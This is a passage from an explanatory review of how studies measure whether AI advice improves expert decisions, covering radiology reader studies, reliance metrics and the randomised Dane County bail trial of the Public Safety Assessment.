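Six of the changes were at low suspicion, where it is unclear which decision the AI supported. Of the other 210, 179 followed the AI and 31 went against it. If second thoughts unrelated to the AI were equally likely to go either way, they would account for about 62 of the 210 changes, 31 in each direction. The true number could be higher, because experts may correct errors on a second look without the AI's help, and many of those corrections would happen to agree with it.

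The residents' confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, while their exact agreement with the consensus of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The AI may have reassured them without making them more accurate, but seeing their earlier answers again could also have made them more confident. A control group that saw its earlier answers without any AI output would help distinguish between these explanations.

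### How the timing of advice changes its use

People may also treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer.

When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. On findings where the researchers expected the least disagreement between experts, and so trusted the reference standard most, the results were:

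| | AI shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and accuracy across all findings was almost the same (91% and 90%). With such small groups, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because reopening a finished case takes effort and people may be reluctant to change their answers.

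*From Tool to Teammate* compared the same two workflows in a randomised trial of clinicians diagnosing written cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The 3-point difference between the AI groups wasn't significant, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

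A study that asks for the doctor's answer before showing the AI's output may underestimate both the benefits and the harms of the AI in a hospital that plans to show the output immediately. This design is realistic if the hospital will require an unaided reading first.

### Two studies of the same prostate software

The design may help explain conflicting results for a Siemens system that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), six readers scored scans of 100 patients and then immediately reviewed them with the AI. AUROC was 0.86 without the AI and 0.87 with it. Agreement between readers also stayed about the same, with a kappa of 0.58 without the AI and 0.57 with it (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

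Winkel and colleagues had earlier studied the same platform and found that the AI raised agreement on which scans were suspicious enough to score at least 4 out of 5, from 0.22 to 0.36. Ponsiglione and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier study used a washout, a different reference standard and an older version of the scoring scale.

The washout is a plausible explanation. The readers in the new study changed only 35 of their 600 scores, and each reader's scores with and without the AI were almost identical (kappa above 0.95). Radiologists who return to a scan after several weeks have to search it again, and the AI can guide that search. Another study of the same software, by Labus and colleagues, also used a washout and found that less experienced readers improved. But these comparisons don't show which result is closer to the truth, because the AI may really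 have little effect on doctors who have just formed their own opinion.

The reference standard is a less convincing explanation for the difference in agreement. Winkel and colleagues used the consensus of experienced radiologists, while Ponsiglione and colleagues used biopsies or follow-up. This difference could affect measured accuracy, especially if the AI and the consensus panel made the same mistakes. But kappa compares readers with one another, not with the correct answer, so changing the reference standard for the same readings would not change kappa.

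The readers in the new study may also have had less to gain from the AI, because they worked at a specialist cancer centre, knew each patient's blood test results, and already agreed fairly well without it. To isolate the effect of the washout, researchers would need to randomly assign readers to the two procedures and give both groups the same cases.

### Experts and cases are both samples

Researchers usually want a result that holds for experts and cases beyond those in the study. A **multi-reader multi-case** analysis treats both as samples, so its estimate of uncertainty includes how much the result might vary with different experts or cases.

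Suppose every expert reads every case with and without the AI, and scores 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The AI's effect on one expert's reading of one case is then +100, 0 or −100. Some experts benefit more than others, and the average benefit varies between experts with an SD of 5 points. It varies between cases with an SD of 30. The remaining variation, which is specific to one expert's readings of one case, has an SD of 40. With R experts and C cases, the variance of the estimated average effect is:

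variance = 25/R + 900/C + 1600/(RC)

The numerators are the squares of 5, 30 and 40. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, or more if there are very few experts.

| Experts | Cases | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5 + 9 + 3.2 = 17.2 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 + 0.9 + 0.32 = 6.22 | 2.5 points |
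| 50 | 100 | 0.5 + 9 + 0.32 = 9.82 | 3.1 points |

The two larger studies both have 5,000 pairs of readings, but here adding cases is better than adding experts. With 100 cases, the standard error would be at least 3 points however many experts took part, because they would all read the same cases. With 5 experts, it would be at least 2.2 points however many cases they read. If experts varied more, recruiting more of them could be better. With an SD of 15 across experts instead of 5, the standard error would be 6.8 points for 5 experts and 1,000 cases, and 3.7 points for 50 experts and 100 cases.

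Treating the 500 pairs of readings in the smallest study as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.1. This mistake can make chance variation look like a real effect. The residents in the mammography study raised 125 categories and lowered 91. Treating all 216 changes as independent would give a p-value of about 0.025, suggesting that seeing the AI's output made residents more suspicious. But one resident raised 14 and lowered 2, while another raised 7 and lowered 23. When Cîrlig and colleagues accounted for repeated readings by the same residents and of the same breasts, the p-value was 0.40.

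### How many are enough

In their example of scans for a torn aorta, Hillis and Schartz calculated that a study with six radiologists would need 170 cases and one with five would need 213. With three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. If the researchers only wanted to draw conclusions about the five radiologists in the study, they would need 126 cases, because they could ignore the uncertainty about other radiologists.

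Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for drawing conclusions about readers in general. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

The best number also depends on who the readers are. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a study of 500 cases with 17 readers. Nine were residents, because the researchers expected residents to differ from one another more than senior doctors do.

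### What two or five readers can show

In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) had one junior and one senior radiologist read scans of 100 patients. The design handled order well because each session mixed assisted and unassisted scans, and each scan appeared in the other condition about 40 days later. The junior radiologist found 37 of 47 aneurysms without the AI and 39 with it, while the senior radiologist found 41 in both conditions.

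The junior radiologist's gain of 4 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). The researchers used McNemar's test, which depends only on the aneurysms that a reader found in one condition and missed in the other. The p-value implies that the junior found eight aneurysms only with the AI and six only without it. These counts give an approximate 95% confidence interval from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 20, so the AI could have helped the radiologist a lot, made no difference or done harm.

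The researchers had also predicted that the AI would leave the senior's sensitivity and both readers' specificity "statistically equivalent". McNemar's test can't establish that, because it tests for a difference, and a small study may fail to detect even a large one. To show equivalence, researchers need to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points either way, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. The junior's specificity fell from 71% to 68%, with an approximate interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 11, which is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points.

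The study gives clearer evidence that the AI slowed down these two radiologists, whose median reading times rose by about 15 seconds per scan. But because it had only one radiologist at each level of experience, it can't show whether experience or some other personal difference explains the contrast between them.

*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* had five readers, enough for a limited comparison by experience. All three less experienced doctors improved with the AI, by 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC, while the two senior radiologists gained only about 0.01. Everyone read the 82 X-rays unaided first and again with the AI four weeks later. This order kept the AI from influencing the unaided readings, but practice could explain some of the gain. The senior radiologists had the same practice and barely improved, which is some evidence against a large practice effect, although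 they also had less room to improve.

Together, the three doctors made a net nine more correct detections with the AI, but they all read the same 26 X-rays with fractures. As few as four of those X-rays could account for all nine, so a different set of fractures might have given a much smaller gain. The researchers acknowledge that they used a simpler method than a multi-reader multi-case analysis, which limits how far the result applies to other doctors. At least one p-value also looks wrong. The junior radiologist found 19 fractures unaided and 22 with the AI, and the paper reports p = 0.034 from McNemar's test. That test can't give a p-value below 0.08 for a net gain of three.

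### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

Small studies often miss real effects. Suppose an AI truly adds 5 points to accuracy. In the example above with 5 experts and 100 cases, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the study would have less than a one in four chance of finding a significant improvement. If four teams ran such studies, probably no more than one would report a benefit, and a reader who counted significant results might conclude that the AI doesn't work.

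The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows which effects the study has ruled out. Hillis and Schartz recommend that researchers decide before the study on the smallest difference that would matter to patients, plan the numbers of readers and cases to detect it, and report the interval afterwards. In the data behind their aorta example, five radiologists read scans of 114 patients. One kind of scan had an AUROC 0.044 higher than the other, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.088. If a difference must be at least 0.08 to matter to patients, the study neither establishes nor rules out that the scan with the higher AUROC is worth using.

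## Measuring decision quality and use of the AI

Even a study with enough experts and cases can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers can measure how good people's decisions are, how people use the AI's advice, and what they say about their trust or confidence. One of these measures can rise while another falls, so researchers can't substitute one for another.

### Decision quality

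| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | Which errors people make, and how bad they are |
| Cost-weighted loss | (Misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm) ÷ cases | Disagreement about the costs |
| AUROC | Share of sick-healthy pairs in which the sick patient gets the higher rating, with ties counting half | Whether people act at a sensible cut-off, and whether their probabilities are calibrated |
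| Squared error (Brier score) | Average of (reported probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | What people would do at that probability |
| Time | Total time ÷ cases | Whether the decisions are right, and any work passed to colleagues |

For example, a doctor who estimates an 80% chance of illness for a patient who is ill and 30% for one who is healthy has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, for an average of 0.065. None of these measures shows whether patients live longer or courts treat defendants better. Testing that requires a trial in live practice.

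Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity can all change when people become more or less willing to flag a case, even if they are no better at telling cases apart. Suppose a radiologist sorts 1,000 scans by how suspicious they look:

| Suspicion | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 |
| Medium | 30 | 270 |
| Low | 10 | 540 |

If a radiologist flags every scan of medium or high suspicion, her sensitivity is 90%, her specificity is 60% and she classifies 63% of patients correctly. If she flags only the highly suspicious scans, her sensitivity is 60%, her specificity is 90% and she classifies 87% correctly. An AI that only led her to stop flagging medium-suspicion scans would therefore appear to raise her accuracy by 24 percentage points. Her AUROC would be 0.825 in both cases.

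The change is still an improvement if a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, because she misses 30 more diseased patients but avoids 270 false alarms. But the hospital might get the same improvement without buying an AI, by asking her to flag fewer scans. Researchers can separate the two effects if they collect a rating as well as a decision for each case. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers, for example, may mostly have changed their threshold.

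### How people use the advice

Measures of use are easiest to compare on a single set of results. Suppose an expert and an AI each judge 100 cases with two possible answers:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 60 | 10 |
| Expert wrong | 20 | 10 |

Without the AI's help, the expert is right on 70 cases. The AI is right on 80. Both are right on 60, and they disagree on 30, of which the expert gets 10 right and the AI gets 20 right. After seeing the AI's answers, the expert keeps her own answer on 6 of those 10 cases and adopts the AI's on 10 of those 20. She doesn't change her answer when they agree, so she ends up with 60 + 6 + 10 = 76 correct decisions.

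| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 84/100 = 84% | How often do the AI and the final decision coincide? |
| Switching | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 14/30 = 47% | How often does she give way? |
| Relative AI reliance | Errors corrected by adopting right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 10/20 = 50% | How often does good advice correct her? |
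| Under-reliance | 1 − relative AI reliance | 10/20 = 50% | How often does she reject advice that would have corrected her? |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where only the expert was right | 6/10 = 60% | How often does she resist bad advice? |
| Over-reliance | 1 − relative self-reliance | 4/10 = 40% | How often does bad advice spoil a right answer? |

A hospital that wants to know whether the AI helps this expert should compare the 76 cases she gets right with it to the 70 she gets right alone. To find out whether she adds anything to the AI's accuracy, it should compare 76 with the 80 the AI gets right alone. The hospital can't answer either question from the reliance rates alone, because they don't include the number of cases that only she or only the AI got right. Suppose the expert had been more accurate than the AI, with 20 cases that only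 she got right and 10 that only the AI got right. With the same over-reliance of 40% and under-reliance of 50%, she would get 60 + 12 + 5 = 77 right with the AI, down from 80 on her own.

The 84% agreement also overstates the AI's influence, because she and the AI already agreed on 70 cases before she saw its advice. Measuring how often she switched to the AI's answer leaves out those cases, but it counts good and bad changes alike. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish machine translations were safe to pass on to a neighbour, before and after giving them one of four kinds of feedback on the translation. Feedback that directly assessed the translation, such as highlighted errors, changed more decisions than feedback that helped people compare it with the original, but it also led more people to abandon correct decisions.

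The two "relative" measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. This is reasonable, but it means the measures miss false reassurance. In the 10 cases that the expert and the AI both got wrong, the AI's agreement may have stopped the expert from taking a second look.

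Other researchers count those cases, so "over-reliance" can mean quite different things. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 judged people by whether they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, whatever they had first thought, and another 10 used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The formulas in the review's own appendix divide by all initial disagreements. On the 100 cases, the three methods give these results:

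| What researchers divide by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where only the expert, or only the AI, was right | 4/10 = 40% | 10/20 = 50% |
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 14/20 = 70% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| All initial disagreements | 4/30 = 13% | 10/30 = 33% |

The expert's main problem is over-reliance by the second method and under-reliance by the other two. Readers should therefore check the denominators before comparing rates from different studies.

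Researchers can calculate the relative measures only if people answer before seeing the advice. Without that first answer, researchers can measure only how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Following more advice or choosing better

People have a threshold for following the AI as well as for flagging a scan, and a change in either threshold can look like better judgement. The expert in the example switched to the AI's answer in 14 of 30 disagreements and got 76 cases right. If she had picked those 14 at random, she would have averaged 74.7, so choosing when to switch added only 1.3. If she had switched in 24 of the 30, also picked at random, she would have averaged 78. Her accuracy would have risen even though she was no longer judging which advice to follow.

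*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. In one of its examples, an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions. A person who follows 7 of the AI's recommendations could get anywhere from 4 to 10 decisions right, depending on which 7 they follow. So neither accuracy nor the amount of reliance alone can show whether an explanation or a new display has improved people's judgement.

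A simple check is to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. If both rates rise, people have probably just become more willing to follow the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, which also suggests greater willingness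 to follow the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment is harder to interpret. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not statistically significant. The highlighting may simply have made people follow the AI more. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this would have lowered self-reliance significantly, but their results can't rule it out, since their figures imply a confidence interval for the change in self-reliance from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5.

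The accuracy results are stronger evidence that the highlights helped. After seeing the AI's advice, people with highlights became 2.5 points more accurate and people without them became 1.6 points less accurate, a significant difference. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, so following it more often at random would not have improved accuracy. This design tests judgement well, but it is a poor guide to how the same people would do with an AI that is usually right.

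### The problem of hindsight

Over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the expert didn't know when she decided. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases where the AI is 90% confident, and the AI is right on 90 of them. If nothing distinguishes its 10 errors from the rest, she should follow it every time. She will then be right on 90 cases, but her over-reliance will be 100%, because she followed the AI on all 10 cases where it was wrong. A colleague who tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the AI will have a lower over-reliance, about 50%, but will be right on only about 50 cases.

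*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this way of scoring "outcome-graded" and gives the example of two identical loan applications. An AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. By the usual definition, the loan officer was right to follow the AI on one application and wrong to follow it on the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. Hullman and colleagues apply the same principle to taking an umbrella on a day that stays dry.

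A perfect score for outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let anyone check its answers. Two people follow it whenever it is right and otherwise answer for themselves. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both have almost perfect reliance, but the second person makes more than twice as many mistakes.

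Outcome-graded scores are still useful despite this objection, because a hospital has good reason to want to know how often an AI's errors will turn correct diagnoses into wrong ones, whether or not its doctors could have known better. But the scores can't show that the doctors used poor judgement. The strategy-graded definition addresses that question, but researchers then have to decide what the doctor should have taken into account, and their choice can change whether the same decision counts as sensible or careless. If she knows only how accurate she and the AI are on average, her best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate. If she also knows that the AI rarely raises false alarms, she should accept its positive findings and check its negative ones.

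### Separating the two losses

Guo and colleagues apply the strategy-graded idea by calculating how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare it with the level an ideal decision maker would choose.

To apply this to the 100 cases, suppose again that the AI does better on clear images and the expert on blurred ones:

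| Disagreements | Only the AI right | Only the expert right |
|---|---|---|
| 21 clear images | 18 | 3 |
| 9 blurred images | 2 | 7 |

An ideal decision maker would follow the AI only on the clear images, which account for 21 of the 30 disagreements (70%), and would get 60 + 18 + 7 = 85 decisions right. The expert followed the AI in 14 disagreements (47%), so by this definition she under-relied on it.

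An ideal decision maker who may follow the AI only 14 times would use all 14 on clear images and expect 12 of them to be right. She would keep the expert's answer on the rest, expecting 1 right among the other 7 clear images and 7 right among the blurred ones. With the 60 that the expert and the AI both had right from the start, that makes 80. Following the AI too rarely therefore loses 85 − 80 = 5 correct decisions, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The real expert got 76 right, so following the AI on the wrong cases loses another 4, which they call discrimination loss.

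These results show that training should teach the expert to follow the AI more often, mainly on clear images. A manager who saw only the simple rate, that she accepted bad advice 40% of the time, might instead tell her to trust the AI less.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, none of them with professionals. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, and people needed help recognising the questions on which it was likely to fail.

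The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by considering their answers along with the AI's, so the experiment was a poor test of synergy. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Having them answer before they saw the AI's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. The original analysis had found no clear difference in accuracy.

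The method depends on a good estimate of how often the AI is right on each kind of case. This is easy to estimate when images are either clear or blurred, but most real cases are unique. Guo and colleagues suggest two estimates. One groups similar cases, which may hide differences that an expert could see. The other treats the answer to each case as known, which reintroduces hindsight. For the 100 cases, this second estimate would put the best possible score at 90, because an all-knowing user would choose correctly in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues used it for their main results and report that their conclusions also held when they grouped the cases. Even with a good estimate, the method can't show whether people follow the AI on the wrong cases because they misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves.

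### What people say about trust and confidence

Researchers usually measure trust and confidence by averaging people's ratings on a scale. These ratings help predict whether experts will want a tool, but they only weakly predict how people use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting words left average trust almost unchanged (4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them), although people became more willing to accept correct advice.

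Confidence is easier to evaluate if people give it as a probability, because researchers can compare it with how often those people are right. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Some researchers combine confidence and accuracy in one score by giving more weight to decisions that people are confident about. Ki and colleagues use such a score to measure appropriate reliance, but one could calculate it for someone who had never seen the AI, so it is better described as a measure of decision quality.

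Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed how far confidence and accuracy can diverge. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap. Participants read on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and they earned more for correct answers.

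| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people much more accurate without making them more confident, while the explanation increased only their confidence. If researchers had measured only confidence, they would have concluded that only the explanation helped.

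Everyone saw the stages in the same order, and no group took a third look without an explanation, so the extra look could account for some of the rise in confidence. Explanations might still improve accuracy slightly, since a small benefit could easily go undetected with 27 people. The evidence is clearer that people used the AI's answers poorly, because anyone who always adopted them would have been right about 76% of the time if the stated figure held. Each additional point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

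In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to work alone or with one of four displays. They chose puzzles so that the AI was right on 60%. They measured agreement with right answers and "error recovery", the share of the AI's errors for which people found the correct answer themselves. Rejecting the AI isn't enough for recovery, because each puzzle has several wrong answers. Accuracy is then a weighted average of the two:

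accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery

With written explanations, people agreed with the AI in 84.2% of the cases where it was right and answered correctly in 16.2% of the cases where it was wrong, for an overall accuracy of 57%. With the AI's probabilities for every option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%, for an overall accuracy of 60.5%. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, but they illustrate how the AI's accuracy can determine which display looks better. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been higher with written explanations (77%) than with probabilities (72%).

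A third experiment, in which 80 people answered questions from the law school admission test, found that written explanations from a language model improved judgement. Compared with seeing the AI's answer alone, seeing the explanations raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 89.2% on questions the AI got right, and from 27.5% to 47.5% on those it got wrong. Greater willingness to follow the AI could explain the first of these increases but not the second. People also rated these explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, so their opinions matched their performance. In the puzzle experiment, participants gave the highest ratings to the probabilities, which had no significant advantage in accuracy.

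## Trials in live practice

Researchers need a live trial, in which professionals use an AI on current cases, to find out whether it changes what happens to people. The professionals are answerable for each decision and have to make it in the time the job allows. At bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a court official typically sees 20 to 40 arrestees in an afternoon and spends three to seven minutes on each (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). Researchers have less control in a live trial, because they can't treat the same patient twice, once with the AI and once without, or deliberately give wrong advice to see who follows it.

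A trial can be randomised and test a certified product without taking place in live practice. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also summarises the underlying preprint, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. The 82 physicians diagnosed three written scenarios taken from published case reports, so their answers did not affect any patient's care.

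The share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the physicians' usual resources. Without the second group for comparison, the software would have appeared to raise that share by 11 percentage points. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 without it. But three cases are very few, and a physician in a clinic also has to examine the patient and decide which findings to type in.

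### Outcomes that the decision hides

Bail is the standard example of the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The court will eventually learn whether a released arrestee commits another crime, but nobody learns what a jailed arrestee would have done if released.

Testing an AI on past cases is difficult because the records include outcomes only for people whom judges released. Judges may have released them because of something they heard in court that isn't in the data. Comparing judges by the outcomes of their releases is difficult for a similar reason. Suppose one judge releases 75 of 100 arrestees and 15 of those released offend, while another releases 10 of 100 and 1 offends. The second judge's releases look safer (10% offend, compared with 20%), but that judge may have jailed dozens of people who would not have offended.

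### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score, simpler than most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments. It uses an arrestee's age, current charge and criminal history to produce ratings from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, plus a flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of such scores in judges' real decisions.

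A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the court received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. The main decision was whether to require cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court with no money paid in advance. In both groups, the decision-maker had a police account of the incident and often heard about the arrestee's job and family, which the PSA does not consider.

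*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's first year. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, but each group had 705 signature bonds. The printout seems to have affected which defendants had to pay cash bail more than how many did.

Court commissioners made these decisions, and there was probably more than one, although both papers write about "the judge" and Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" in the two groups. Greiner and colleagues cite a Commissioner Hanson, and PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing at which someone named Asmus decided. The exact number matters because the 1,891 cases provide a lot of evidence about arrestees in this county but little about how other commissioners would respond to the same printout.

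### Why the difference in errors can be known

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then offends. The other is imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind is hidden, so nobody can calculate either group's error rate. The difference between the two rates can still be calculated, as this invented example shows. It treats a signature bond as release:

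| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrestees | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 75 | 72 |
| Released and offended | 15 | 12 |
| Released and did not offend | 60 | 60 |
| Not released | 25 | 28 |

Visible errors fall from 15 to 12. Without AI, there could be between 0 and 25 hidden errors, so the total error rate could be between 15% and 40%.

But because people were assigned to groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. Call this number N. In each group, 60 of these people were released and the other N − 60 were held needlessly, so the number of hidden errors is the same in both. The error rate is therefore 3 points lower with AI, whatever N is. For example, if N is 70, there are 25 errors without AI and 22 with it. If N is 80, there are 35 and 32.

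The hidden errors don't have to be equal for this to work. Suppose that with AI the judge releases only 70 people, of whom 12 offend and 58 do not. Two more harmless people are then held than without AI, so total errors fall by only 1 point. If holding a harmless person is *c* times as bad as releasing someone who offends, the change in cost per 100 arrestees is −3 + 2*c*. The AI then helps only if *c* is below 1.5. In general:

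change in cost = change in released people who offend − *c* × change in released people who don't

Every quantity on the right is observable except *c*, which is a value judgement.

The same calculation works on the trial's own data. These are the figures for new crimes in Imai and colleagues' version:

| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
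| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

With the two errors weighted equally, the error rate fell by about 1.7 points. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5.5, so the data are compatible with either a useful improvement or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, which usually narrows the interval. They also found no significant change, whether the outcome was new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

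### Why an AI-alone system can only be bounded

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, but researchers can calculate what the PSA would have recommended in every case. Where the PSA's recommendation was cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the outcome shows which was right. Where the recommendation and the commissioner's decision were both cash bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison.

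In the group without printouts, 89 people received cash bail although the PSA favoured a signature bond, and it is unknown whether they would have offended on a signature bond. If all 89 would have, the commissioners avoided 89 errors by departing from the PSA; if none would have, they made 89 errors by doing so. The difference in error rates could therefore lie within a range about 19 percentage points wide. Data from the other group narrow this range to about 14 points or less, because commissioners with printouts gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended them, so more of the outcomes could be observed.

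Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the commissioners did. For violent crime, its total error rate was also significantly higher, but that result depends heavily on weighting the two kinds of error equally. Only about 5% of arrestees went on to commit a violent crime, so never imposing cash bail would have been wrong only about 5% of the time. Equal weighting therefore strongly favored the commissioners, who imposed cash bail in 25% of cases, over the PSA, which recommended it in 36%. A county that considers a violent crime many times worse than needless bail might rank the PSA and the commissioners differently.

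The same method can produce bounds for any rule that researchers can apply to the old cases, even one that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it with a large language model, which also did worse than the human decision-makers.

### What the method assumes

The subtraction depends on the two groups containing the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. Random assignment makes this true at the start, but it stays true only if the printout affects arrestees solely through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues say this assumption fails if hearing about the recommendation from a judge changes how an arrestee behaves. At the hearing PBS Wisconsin describes, Asmus told the court in front of the defendant that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

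Supervision after release is probably a bigger problem. Greiner and colleagues report that when the commissioner sent an arrestee to the county's pretrial service without naming a supervision level, staff used the level on the printout if there was one and otherwise used their own judgement. The printout could therefore lead to different supervision for two people with the same bond. If closer supervision prevented some crimes, the method would wrongly attribute that effect to the bail decisions.

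The method also assumes that the printout in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. A commissioner who sees printouts for half of all arrestees may start to judge the other half in the same way, which would shrink the measured effect. The analysis includes only each person's first case in the study, so the decisions it covers can't be influenced by an earlier printout about the same person, but they can still be influenced by what a commissioner learned from other people's printouts.

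Finally, cash bail counts as the "correct" decision for an arrestee who would offend whatever the commissioner decided, even though it would not prevent the offense. The trial's final results suggest that such arrestees were common.

### The final results

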